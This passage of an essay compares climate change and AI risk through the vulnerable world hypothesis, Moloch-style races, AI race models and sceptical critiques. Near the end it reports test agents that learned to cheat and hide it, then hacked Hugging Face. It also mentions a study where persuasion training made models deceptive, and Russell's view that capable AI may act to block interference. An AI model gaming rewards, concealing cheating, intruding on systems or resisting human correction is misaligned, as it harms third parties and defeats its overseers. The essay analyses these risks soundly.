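The premise about irrecoverable error is true of existential catastrophes by definition. Ord points out that people usually learn by trial and error, but nobody can learn from a disaster that ends humanity. Whether climate change could be such a disaster is less clear, and Ord is unsure that even the worst warming would be. Since even late cuts in emissions prevent some harm, the premise fits a loss of control over AI much better, if such a loss is possible at all.

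If the risk of an irrecoverable error were, for illustration, 10 percent in every century, humanity would have less than an even chance of lasting seven centuries. But if the risk began at 10 percent and halved each century, the chance of lasting indefinitely would be about 81 percent. Long-term survival therefore depends on whether the risk keeps falling, and wisdom could in principle lag behind power forever without disaster. This is why Ord wants to get the risk low and keep it low. He suggests giving future people a voice in politics, as Wales has tried to do with a commissioner for future generations, and even writing a constitution for humanity.

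An alternative to slowing everything down is to change the order in which inventions arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls this differential technological development. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to build. The same reasoning favours developing cheap clean energy before new ways to extract oil, and methods of controlling AI before more capable AI.

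### Measuring wisdom

The premise that wisdom grows slowly is the hardest to test because there is no agreed way to measure wisdom. Life Itself's *Wisdom Gap* cites the growing climate crisis as evidence that wisdom has not kept up with technology. *In Tech We Trust* (Pollock, Barbier and Bell, 2026) adds that climate plans increasingly depend on inventions that do not exist yet. These are reasonable complaints, but it is circular to use the crisis as evidence for the gap and then use the gap to explain the crisis. That explanation would need some sign of wisdom that we could observe separately from the crisis.

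The fall in deaths from disasters may be one sign that human wisdom has grown too. The World Meteorological Organization has estimated that storms, floods, droughts and similar events killed about 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and fewer than 20,000 a year in the 2010s, even though recorded disasters increased greatly. In 1970 a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, and in 2007 one of similar strength killed a few thousand. Greater wealth explains some of this decline, but so do warnings, shelters and volunteers who go door to door. Safer flying may be another sign. According to Arnold Barnett of MIT, the risk of death on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings around 1970 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators acted on what they found.

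Bangladesh's success in protecting people from cyclones and the airlines' success in preventing crashes are good evidence that people get better at governing danger, sometimes quickly. But both had many earlier disasters to learn from, so their success is limited evidence of how well people would handle a danger that allows only one mistake.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, is better evidence, since governments acted before the worst harm occurred. Chemists had published the warning in 1974, thirteen years before the treaty. Sagan testified about greenhouse gases in 1985, and global emissions are now far higher. Bostrom mentions both cases and says that the record on warming does not inspire confidence. The time between a credible warning and effective action may be the most useful measure of wisdom we have, if we compare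 it with the time the danger allows. Thirteen years was quick enough for the ozone layer, but nobody knows how long we have with AI.

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, but that outcome is consistent with either a high or a low risk. Bostrom believes humanity has avoided destroying itself because it has "just been lucky", and he cites an estimate that the chance of avoiding nuclear war in that period was below 50 percent. He also mentions scholars, such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the danger was always very low because leaders on both sides were wise enough, or at least frightened enough, to avoid war.

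### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom avoids much of this trouble by naming the conditions that make powerful inventions dangerous, instead of talking about wisdom in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. According to an entry on the EA Forum, Bertrand Russell gave an early version of the idea in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords.

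Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless people leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interest, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's population dies or the world economy shrinks by more than half for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

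He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could do this and illustrates each with a scenario. In "easy nukes" (Type-1), anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and a few people out of billions are bound to use one. In "safe first strike" (Type-2a), a few powerful states each gain by attacking before the others do. In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), many people each do slight damage for an ordinary benefit, and the total damage is devastating. In "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), a physics experiment that everyone expected to be safe destroys the planet.

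The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 makes that last kind of mistake more plausible. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Other scientists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

Actual climate change has the form of Type-2b, but Bostrom does not present it as a black ball. He cites forecasts of roughly 3 to 4.5°C of warming by 2100, while his example of a clear threat to civilization is an imagined planet that would warm by 15 or 20°C. So he is less willing than Ord to place climate change in the same class as the worst AI outcomes.

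He also doubts that better motives would help much with Type-2b. Suppose that an action saves each person a share of their income, and that civilization collapses if half the world does it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt that many people. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 percent, this would prevent disaster only in cases where the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

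The remedy depends on the type. "Worse global warming" calls for a body able to make every state do its part, but not for watching everyone, because dangerous emissions take years to build up and governments can punish polluters afterwards. "Easy nukes" might require constant surveillance, and Bostrom describes a world in which everybody wears a necklace of cameras and microphones. He admits that such a system could serve a tyrant and does not say whether it would be worth having. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Jonas faced a similar objection because he considered whether a tyranny might cope better than a democracy with an ecological crisis.

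AI could fall under any of the four types. A model that helped amateurs make a pathogen would be an example of "easy nukes". The slow automation that Seth Baum described, in which people hand over one process after another, fits "worse global warming" and is the case most like climate change. If a united and careful world agreed to switch on a system it wrongly believed was safe, that would be a Type-0 accident.

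In a footnote, Bostrom classifies a race to develop superintelligence as Type-2a. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. More foresight might not prevent an unsafe launch, because the developer could see the danger and go ahead anyway.

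## The view that competition and incentives produce both threats

Some writers think both threats arise mainly from competitive pressure, and that decent, clear-sighted people would still overheat the planet and build dangerous AI if they had to compete under present rules. A developer who launches an unsafe system for fear of a less careful rival need not be proud, greedy or short-sighted. Similarly, when one person at a concert stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and everyone ends up less comfortable with the same view as before. Nobody in the audience is wicked or foolish, so a rule about staying seated would do more good than moral appeals or explanations.

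### Alexander's Moloch

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist with a widely read blog, asks who keeps a system going if everyone in it hates it. He takes his answer from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, an ancient god who demanded the sacrifice of children, stands for whatever is cruel in modern life. Alexander doesn't believe Moloch exists, but he likes the answer because it "throws into relief the degree to which the system isn't an agent" (quoted in Language Log's *Moloch's bargain*), meaning that nobody is in charge who could be persuaded or overthrown.

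The blogger Zvi's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen such situations in the essay. The one closest to pollution involves a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if nobody filters it, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, so the others soon start switching theirs off too. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, the farmer who stopped first earns only $600.

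In general, one competitor gets more of what they are all competing for by sacrificing something else they all value. The others must make the same sacrifice or lose their place to someone who will. Alexander thinks that spare resources, physical limits and coordination slow this process. For example, an employer gains nothing by making people work all night if exhausted people make expensive mistakes. But he expects technology to weaken all three restraints, and a machine that never tires would remove the physical limit in this example. In one of the worst outcomes he describes, a superintelligent AI pursues some arbitrary goal at the expense of everything else.

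Limited experimental evidence suggests that competition can corrupt AI systems as well as their makers. Language Log discusses Alexander's essay alongside a paper by Batu El and James Zou, who trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The training made the models more persuasive but also more deceptive.

### Ten states and one atmosphere

States that share an atmosphere are in much the same position as the fish farmers. Suppose each of ten states can cut its emissions at a cost of 6, and each cut reduces warming by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten. (The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.) A state that cuts pays 6 and gets back 1, so it ends up 5 worse off than if it hadn't, whatever the other states do. If every state reasons like this, nobody cuts and each gets 0. If all ten cut, each would receive 10, pay 6 and come out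 4 ahead. But a state that stopped cutting while the other nine continued would do even better, with 9.

Most of the value of each cut is a positive externality, since 9 of the 10 units of benefit go to states that didn't pay for it. The standard remedy, which the economist Arthur Pigou made famous in 1920, is to charge people for the harm they do to others. In this example, any penalty above 5 units for failing to cut would make cutting the better choice for every state.

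In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, explains when such a case is a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would rather that all restrict their pollution than that none do, yet each prefers not to restrict its own, whatever the others do. A tragedy of the commons is essentially the same problem with a shared resource. Gardiner finds this diagnosis rather encouraging. People often solve commons problems if they also deal with one another on other matters, as states do on trade and security, because they can agree on penalties for cheats. No world authority exists to enforce penalties on states, but every state would have a reason to help create one.

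Gardiner lists some features of climate change that make agreement harder than this suggests. States don't know how much each will suffer, and some may hope to lose less than their neighbours or even to gain. Modern economies depend so heavily on fossil fuels that the people who profit from them have the motive and the power to resist change. The rich states that have emitted most are less exposed to the worst effects than poor states, which can do little to hold them to account.

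He thinks the conflict between generations is worse still. The ten states in the example act on behalf of all their citizens, including those not yet born. Suppose instead that they care only about people now alive, and that nine-tenths of the benefit of each cut will go to later generations. A cut is then worth only 0.1 to the living citizens of each state. If all ten states cut, their living citizens lose 6 and gain 1. A treaty with penalties can't solve this, because the people who would have to sign it do better without it. Almost every generation would like all generations to show restraint, but the first gains nothing from it, and the next faces the same choice as soon as it comes to power. Later generations can't offer anything in return or threaten to retaliate, because the people they need to influence will be dead.

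### Two laboratories in a race

An AI disaster might come soon enough to harm the people who caused it, which changes the calculation. Suppose two laboratories are competing to build a powerful AI, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and so expects 50. If one rushes, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each laboratory loses 100; otherwise, the one that rushed wins 90 percent of the time. If both rush, the chance of disaster is 20 percent and the odds of winning are even again.

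A laboratory that rushes against a careful rival has an 81 percent chance of winning the prize (90 percent of 90 percent) and a 10 percent chance of losing 100, so it expects 81 − 10 = 71. The careful rival has a 9 percent chance of winning the prize and the same 10 percent chance of losing 100, so it expects 9 − 10 = −1. If both rush, each expects 40 − 20 = 20.

| What a laboratory expects | If its rival is careful | If its rival rushes |
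|---|---|---|
| If it is careful | 50 | −1 |
| If it rushes | 71 | 20 |

Rushing is better in both columns, so both laboratories rush and expect 20, though each could have expected 50 if both had taken care. This resembles the emissions problem with fewer players, unless the disaster is bad enough. Whatever the rival does, rushing adds 31 to a laboratory's expected winnings (81 instead of 50, or 40 instead of 9) and 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Rushing is therefore the better choice only if a tenth of the cost of a disaster is less than 31. If the cost is above 310, even a completely selfish laboratory would slow down without a treaty, whatever its rival does.

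Just below that threshold, if a disaster causes a loss of 300, two rushing laboratories each expect to lose 20. Neither will slow down, because a laboratory that slowed down alone would expect to lose 21.

In the example, an emitter bears only a tenth of the harm it adds. If a state learns that warming is twice as bad as it had thought, a cut becomes worth 2 to it instead of 1, still far less than the cost of 6. A laboratory that causes a disaster may bear all of the harm, because its owners can't enjoy a prize if they are dead or have lost control of the world. Beliefs about the danger therefore matter much more in the AI race. Suppose that the disaster costs 100, as before, and that each laboratory that rushes adds the same amount of risk. Care then becomes the better choice for any laboratory that puts this amount above about 21 percent, rather than at 10. Two executives with identical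 incentives may make opposite choices because one thinks the risk is 2 percent and the other 30, and the less worried one will probably win.

The race also has an externality, because the laboratories do not count losses to everyone else. If a disaster would cause the rest of the world a loss of 10,000, a laboratory that rushes imposes an expected loss of 1,000 on outsiders for a chance at a prize of 100.

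This affects how much good a little altruism would do. A reply to Alexander on the blog Nintil objects that he seems to assume people are 100 percent selfish, and argues that things look much more hopeful if they are 95 percent selfish. That may be right about the race. A laboratory that gave outsiders' losses 5 percent of the weight it gave its own would count the disaster as a loss of 600, and would take care. But a state that gave other states' benefits a weight of 5 percent would value its own emissions cut at 1.45, and would still refuse to make it because it would lose 6 by doing so. It would make the cut only if it gave those benefits a weight of at least about 56 percent.

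Concern for the world can also make people race harder. If each laboratory distrusts the other's values and counts its rival's victory as a loss of 50, rushing remains the better choice until the loss from a disaster reaches 515, instead of 310.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined this kind of distrust in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the best-known published model of an AI race. Any number of teams can compete. Each has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI is safe. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the team's "enmity". If enmity is 0, the team is equally happy with a safe victory by any team, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's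 safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's skill and that the leader is ahead of the second team by 0.4. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than 0.4 below the leader's, which would make its victory less valuable because its AI would be more likely to cause a disaster. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the second team to overtake. If enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.8 and the chance falls to 20 percent. If enmity is 0.4 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

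Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that additional teams can increase the danger. If the teams know one another's skill, this is because the leader's advantage over the second-best team tends to be smaller when there are more teams. More surprisingly, they found that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities, since a leader who discovers a close rival has a reason to skimp on safety. This finding weakens the hope that better foresight will protect us, but it concerns knowledge of the competition. Better knowledge of the danger itself could have the opposite effect, as the two laboratories show.

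A race of this kind happens only if the laboratories care which of them wins. If each were equally happy for either to succeed, rushing would only add risk, and neither would do it. The emissions problem can arise without rivalry, because a state saves 6 by not cutting even if it has no wish to beat its neighbours.

### Rönn's Darwinian demons

Kristian Rönn has worked on both problems. He founded a company that helps businesses calculate their carbon emissions, and he now runs another that develops ways to track AI chips. In *The Darwinian Trap*, he argues that climate change and the dangers of AI come less from bad people than from evolutionary forces that reward short-term success. In *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he said he knew the word "Moloch" but chose "Darwinian" to emphasise that the problem originates in natural selection.

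In the Clearer Thinking interview *Darwinian Demons* (2025), he defines a Darwinian demon as a selection pressure on an agent to behave in a way that is bad for others. A pressure towards cooperation that benefits everyone is a Darwinian angel. Years ago he wrote simulations of predators and prey, and in most of them everything died. The predators became so good at hunting that they ate all the prey and then starved. Natural selection had favoured the faster predator in each generation, regardless of the famine this would cause several generations later.

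Rönn sees the same process among companies and countries. A country that extracts resources faster than others has a stronger economy, at least for a while. An AI company that pauses will find it harder to attract money and talented staff, so the companies that stay in the lead are those that didn't pause. He points out that the heads of the leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement about extinction but not an open letter from around the same time that called for a pause. He thinks each of them rationalises this by believing that his own side are the good guys, so less safety testing seems justified if it helps them win.

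The evolutionary argument is fairly convincing about companies. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, notes that evolution requires copying, variation among the copies, and a process by which only some survive. Companies do copy one another's business models, and many fail. The argument is less convincing about states, which seldom die and don't have offspring. Canada burns oil, but not because it descends from a long line of states that out-competed those that burned less. There have also been only a handful of leading AI laboratories for selection to act on, and their directors can look more than one generation ahead.

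Biologists use the similar phrase "evolutionary trap" for cases where an animal's instincts no longer suit its surroundings. Newly hatched turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest horizon, which used to be over the sea but is now often lit by street lamps. Søgaard Jørgensen, Lade and colleagues (2023) adapt this idea to humanity as a whole, and ask whether our growing complexity and influence on the planet could become a trap of the same sort. The turtles' mistake doesn't come from competition, so it is closer to what Anders and Ord say about power and wisdom than to an arms race.

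Rönn worries less about a sudden loss of control than about gradual disempowerment, which resembles the slow automation that Seth Baum described. Competition drives this disempowerment, because companies and governments that keep people doing the work and making the decisions will fall behind. Even a dictator has to keep people alive and reasonably healthy while he depends on their labour, but with enough capable machines he might not need them.

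### Russell's oil companies

In a Financial Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, suggests thinking of the fossil fuel industry "as an AI system". He says we gave it the fixed objective of maximising profit "and it has won".

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. He argues that people can hardly ever specify everything they care about, and that a sufficiently capable machine will sacrifice whatever they left out. It may also act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. An oil company fits this description fairly well. Its objective leaves out the climate, and one good way to protect its profits is to prevent governments from changing the rules.

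None of this requires competition. An oil company without competitors would still ignore the harm its products do, though it would probably sell less oil to keep the price up. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1974 that the monopolist is the conservationist's friend. An AI laboratory without rivals could take its time and still give its system the wrong objective. Alexander and Russell therefore describe separate problems, and ending the race would fix only one of them.

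Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they ask, defer and let people switch them off. A carbon tax is a cruder remedy of a similar kind, because it adds something people care about to a company's calculations. But Russell's machines would have to compete too, and he told CNN (2023) that by some estimates fewer than 100 people in the world were working on this approach, while tens of billions of dollars went into the usual one. Fortune (2026) reported in February that analysts expected American capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion that year, and that Russell saw no matching restraint from regulators.

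Russell acknowledges that his oil machine has human components, and this weakens the analogy more than he suggests. Employees can resign or leak documents, courts can fine a company, and its directors can change their minds. The Danish company DONG Energy, for example, sold its oil and gas business in 2017, changed its name to Ørsted and focused on wind power. An AI system contains no people who might change their minds. According to Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Russell thinks AI is now capable enough to achieve its objectives, whatever they are. This is a bold claim about systems that people can still switch off, but if it is true, a badly designed AI would be much harder to reform than an oil company.

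### The Marxist version

Marxists say the incentives come from capitalism. In the preface to *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx said he did not hold individual capitalists responsible for social relations that had made them what they were. In his account, a factory owner who spends his profits on good living or higher wages will lose his customers to one who spends them on better machines. Owners must therefore keep accumulating capital whether or not they are greedy, and the system never reaches a point where it has produced enough.

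The Swedish Marxist Andreas Malm applies this to the climate in *Fossil Capital* (2016). He argues that British cotton manufacturers switched from water power to coal in the nineteenth century even though water was cheaper. Steam engines let them build mills in towns, where workers were plentiful and easy to replace, while water mills had to stand by rivers, where workers were scarce and had more bargaining power. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that AI is capital's ultimate weapon against labour, and that it may make human beings obsolete. On this view, owners adopted both coal and AI partly to depend less on their workers.

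Alexander thought capitalism was a big part of Moloch, but that "it doesn't quite fit" (quoted in the slides *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory*). The history of the Soviet Union supports his view. Its factories had production targets instead of shareholders, yet it was one of the world's largest emitters of carbon dioxide and took part in the most dangerous arms race in history. Some Marxists reply that the Soviet Union was a form of state capitalism, which had to accumulate capital to keep up with its rivals. That may be a fair description, but "capitalism" then covers almost any competition for growth and power, and the theory becomes hard to distinguish from Alexander's. Abolishing private ownership would not be enough to end such competition.

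Malm considers how people's rewards came about and who prefers them as they are, which game theory leaves out. A payoff table shows only what people will do given those rewards.

### Who chooses the incentives?

Critics of the incentives view can reply that the cost of 6 in the emissions example can change. Rönn recalls that Germany spent billions on developing and subsidising solar power, that China later did the same, and that solar power is now cheaper than fossil fuels in most places. If the cost of a cut fell below 1, every state would make the cut out of self-interest. People have also worked to keep bad incentives in place, which makes it harder for them to claim that those incentives left them no choice. The Global Climate Coalition, a group of mostly American companies and trade associations, lobbied throughout the 1990s against binding limits on emissions. In 2025 the investment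 firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to oppose strict regulation of AI.

According to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, Russell has said that it is silly to blame corporations because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". A Marxist might question the "we", since most people have never had a say in company law.

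Defenders of the incentives view can reply that lobbying is also a competition, since a company that refuses to lobby lets its rivals shape the law. The many people who would gain from better rules would each gain only a little, so few of them organise. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and it explains much of why small industries often defeat the wider public. But BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1997 and Shell left the following year, while Exxon stayed. All three sold oil and had similar reasons to protect it, so their incentives must have left them some choice.

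Gardiner is suspicious of the incentives story for another reason. He thinks climate change leaves people very vulnerable to what he calls moral corruption, in which they consider only what excuses them. The usual picture of states caught in a tragedy of the commons suits the present generation because it lets people focus on uncooperative foreigners instead of on what the living are doing to their descendants. Governments can then negotiate weak agreements and celebrate them as achievements. In a 2011 book quoted by the University of Washington (2011), Gardiner calls the global environmental tragedy "most centrally an ethical failure". He therefore accepts much of the incentives analysis, but not as an excuse. His suspicion applies equally to the head of an AI laboratory who says that others will build the technology anyway, which may be true but is also what she would want people to believe.

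Incentives can limit how much it matters who is in charge, but they don't remove individual choice. Rönn cites the events at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and he was back within five days. Rönn concludes that money wins in the end. Money was certainly a strong influence, since many of the employees expected to sell valuable shares, but each of the more than 700 people who signed the letter demanding Altman's return could have refused.

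## The view that what the two share is a habit of predicting catastrophe

Some sceptics explain the fear of AI by saying that some people are inclined to expect catastrophe, or benefit from predicting it, and have moved on from the climate to AI. Explanations from pride, lack of wisdom and competition all assume instead that both dangers are real.

President Trump's remark at the UN was the simplest form of this view. In September 2026 posts collected in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he also called both warnings hoaxes, spread by "the same people", who had gone "on to the next one" when the first failed. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that "we've all seen this movie before", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*.

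The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) is a column about a documentary on Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who tours the world warning about AI. The columnist thinks educated people have an endless appetite for secular stories about the end of the world, especially if the villain is a profitable company, and that Gawdat and Hinton appeared just as demand for climate alarm collapsed. In the columnist's view, the usual remedies of more regulators, institutes and ethics boards would provide jobs for the same educated people.

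### What these sceptics think about the climate

People who share this suspicion disagree about whether climate change is a serious danger. Most who write for Watts Up With That?, a website the American weather presenter Anthony Watts started in 2006, think the danger is greatly exaggerated, and several think the same about AI. Worrall (2026), in *Why the AI Merchants of Doom are Dead Wrong*, correctly objects that hacking a weak computer system does not amount to global doomsday. Four days later, Worrall (2026), in *UN Tries to Insert itself into Calls for AI Regulation*, suggested that the motive for the warnings is that established AI companies want red tape to keep out new competitors.

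Wojick, in *Searching for Relevance, Cash, and the Means to Control All*, blames the alarm about AI on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with each dollar they give. He says its donors pay groups to raise the alarm, which then brings in more money, as he believes happens in the environmental movement. He cites a blog's list of 36 groups that have together received almost half a billion dollars from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Watts Up With That?'s *Much of the AI-will-kill-us-all scare is driven by a charity movement* (2026) makes the same accusation. But a guest post on the same site, *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026), claims that governments exaggerate the climate danger and dismiss the AI danger, both because of their national interests. If that is right, governments at least have no general habit of predicting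 catastrophe.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, he says that society has suffered "a mass demoralization campaign for six decades" under names that include "existential risk" and "sustainability". Six decades takes the campaign back to about the time of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), the book about pesticides that helped start modern environmentalism. Fortune (2023) reports that Andreessen considers technology the solution to environmental degradation, and his manifesto recommends nuclear power because it produces no emissions. But he objects to people who obstruct such technology, and he calls it "a form of murder" to hold back an AI that could have saved lives. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) comments that he would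 have made a powerful case about the harm done by delay if he had left out his list of enemies. That harm is a reason to weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, but it doesn't show that the risks are imaginary.

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, gave four private lectures about the Antichrist in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, he said that the Antichrist of our time would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science. He named as examples Greta Thunberg, the climate campaigner, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Thiel reasons that frightened people will accept a world government if it promises them peace and safety, and that it would become a tyranny. Bostrom's description of a world in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras gives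 some idea of what Thiel fears. Both dangers could be real without contradicting his argument, because he mainly objects to world government as the remedy. But Thiel is predicting a catastrophe too, which weakens his complaint about others who do so.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* appeared in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. Its two writers have spent much of their careers criticising environmentalists for predicting that technology will bring catastrophe, but they say that climate change is a real risk and that AI brings real risks too. Although they claim no expertise in AI, their experience has taught them to ask what steps would lead to a catastrophe and what assumptions lie behind a precise-looking probability.

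They apply this method to the Hugging Face hack and find no sign that the agents had wills of their own. During training, agents earned rewards when they cheated without being caught, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual commercial safeguards switched off. The writers compare such trials to test flights, in which pilots push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails.

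This account is sensible but less reassuring than its supporters suppose. It describes a program causing serious harm that nobody intended, without needing to be conscious, which is most of what people mean by misalignment. Test pilots also fly over empty ground when they can, while these agents broke into someone else's company.

The two writers call misalignment an incoherent idea, because people use the word both for a model that obeys a request to make a bioweapon and for one that disobeys its instructions and hacks a website. They have a point, since a model may do what its users want but not what its makers want, or the reverse. But an idea with unclear boundaries can still apply to clear cases, such as the hacking of Hugging Face, which neither OpenAI nor anyone using its products wanted.

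These critics think the debate about extinction distracts from unusually severe disasters that people might cause with AI, such as a nuclear war that left survivors. They have little in common with Trump beyond a dislike of doomsday talk. They want governments to deal with the dangers of both AI and climate change, and they object to exaggeration partly because it makes that harder.

### Two groups with little contact

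The philosopher Schliesser (2026) thinks the movements warning about climate change and AI hardly overlap. If he is even roughly right, the claim that the same people spread both alarms is mostly wrong. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, he describes two apocalyptic outlooks among scientifically literate people, one about warming and the other about AI, with very little exchange between them. In many countries the first has become associated with the left and centre and the second with the libertarian right. Some people who fear AI are optimistic that technology will solve climate change. Schliesser's account is based on his impression rather than a survey, and some people, such as Guterres and McKibben, warn about both.

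He also denies that fears of this kind must be secular versions of Christianity, although he sees Christian elements in both. The Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote about comets in the first century, was a Stoic, and the Stoics expected worlds to end in catastrophe again and again. After Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, astronomers had a more exact reason to worry, because the planets pull on one another and nobody could prove that these small pulls would not eventually wreck the solar system. Jupiter seemed to be speeding up and Saturn slowing down. In the 1780s the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that these changes reverse themselves over a cycle of about 900 years.

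Schliesser calls this episode scientifically productive because the worry led to new mathematics and then to a reassuring answer. That answer was provisional, since simulations published in 2009 gave about a 1 percent chance that Mercury's orbit will become unstable within five billion years, though few people worry about a danger so distant.

He doesn't expect the present fears to end so happily. Measurements cannot settle who should pay for preventing climate change, or how much risk people should accept. With AI, he worries about systems that design their own successors in steps too fast for people to follow and intervene. He thinks no facts we are likely to discover would remove either fear. This seems too strong. The fall in projected warming has already made the climate outlook less frightening, and a reliable way to inspect an AI system's goals would do a lot to calm people who fear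 loss of control.

Schliesser's main point rests on two senses of "alignment". AI researchers hope to align machines with human aims, but climate campaigners have failed largely because human beings aren't aligned with one another. He admits that "a pun is masquerading as an argument", but there is an argument behind it. Somebody has to decide which aims the machine should serve, and people who try will run into the same disagreements that have held up climate policy. He therefore finds it worrying that those who sincerely fear AI show so little curiosity about why the climate movement failed. Dahlgren, who hoped that the AI safety community would do better, is a partial exception. Unlike Trump, who thinks that people worried about AI are too much like climate campaigners, Schliesser thinks they have learned too little from the climate movement.

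### Where a belief comes from

Even if the sceptics are right about everyone's motives, it would be a mistake to conclude that the dangers are unreal. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, judging a belief false because of how people came to hold it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. Someone who finds out that he has taken the pill should stop trusting his belief, but he has learned nothing about the battle. A pill that made people believe Napoleon lost would be just as bad a source, even though their belief would be true.

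If groups receive money for raising the alarm, their alarm is weaker evidence, and a careful person will look for evidence that doesn't depend on them. Such evidence is easy to find for climate change. Watts Up With That? itself has a page for a satellite temperature record kept at the University of Alabama in Huntsville by two scientists well known for doubting climate alarm, and their record shows warming too. It is harder to find for AI, because the most dangerous systems do not exist yet and the public has to rely more on what experts say. Suspicion about motives is therefore a better objection to warnings about AI than to warnings about the climate, but it cannot show that there is nothing to fear from either.

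Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* handles this view well. It finds the ideas of effective altruists and related groups absurd, and is troubled that so many people who predict doom from AI belong to them, but it says that we can't go from the absurdity of these ideas "to AI is fine". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* is less careful. It complains, fairly, that journalists seldom ask where AI researchers' predictions come from, and suggests that the industry benefits by seeming to have made something awe-inspiring. It then says that the real answer to these predictions concerns their framing and not their probabilities, but the industry's framing doesn't change how likely extinction is.

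These critics also disagree about the motive. Worrall suspects companies that want to shut out competitors, Wojick suspects charities that want donations, and the Spectator columnist suspects experts who want jobs. Each may be right about some people. But anyone can find a motive for almost any belief, including doubt about these risks. Andreessen's firm stands to make a lot of money if governments leave AI alone, and Trump has called the industry a "Golden Goose".

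The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman reverses the accusation in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*. He says that climate denial was a problem of the right twenty years ago and AI denial is now a problem of the left, so people have a habit of looking away from both dangers. Robson, in *Artificial insinuations*, rejects comparisons of this kind. He mocks a Heatmap article that likens the AI industry to Exxon, and says that the oil company's supposed disinformation amounted to a few newspaper advertisements. He leaves out a decade of lobbying by the Global Climate Coalition. But Bregman's argument has the same weakness as Trump's, because a habit of denial would not show that the danger is real.

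### Ehrlich's famines and Simon's bet

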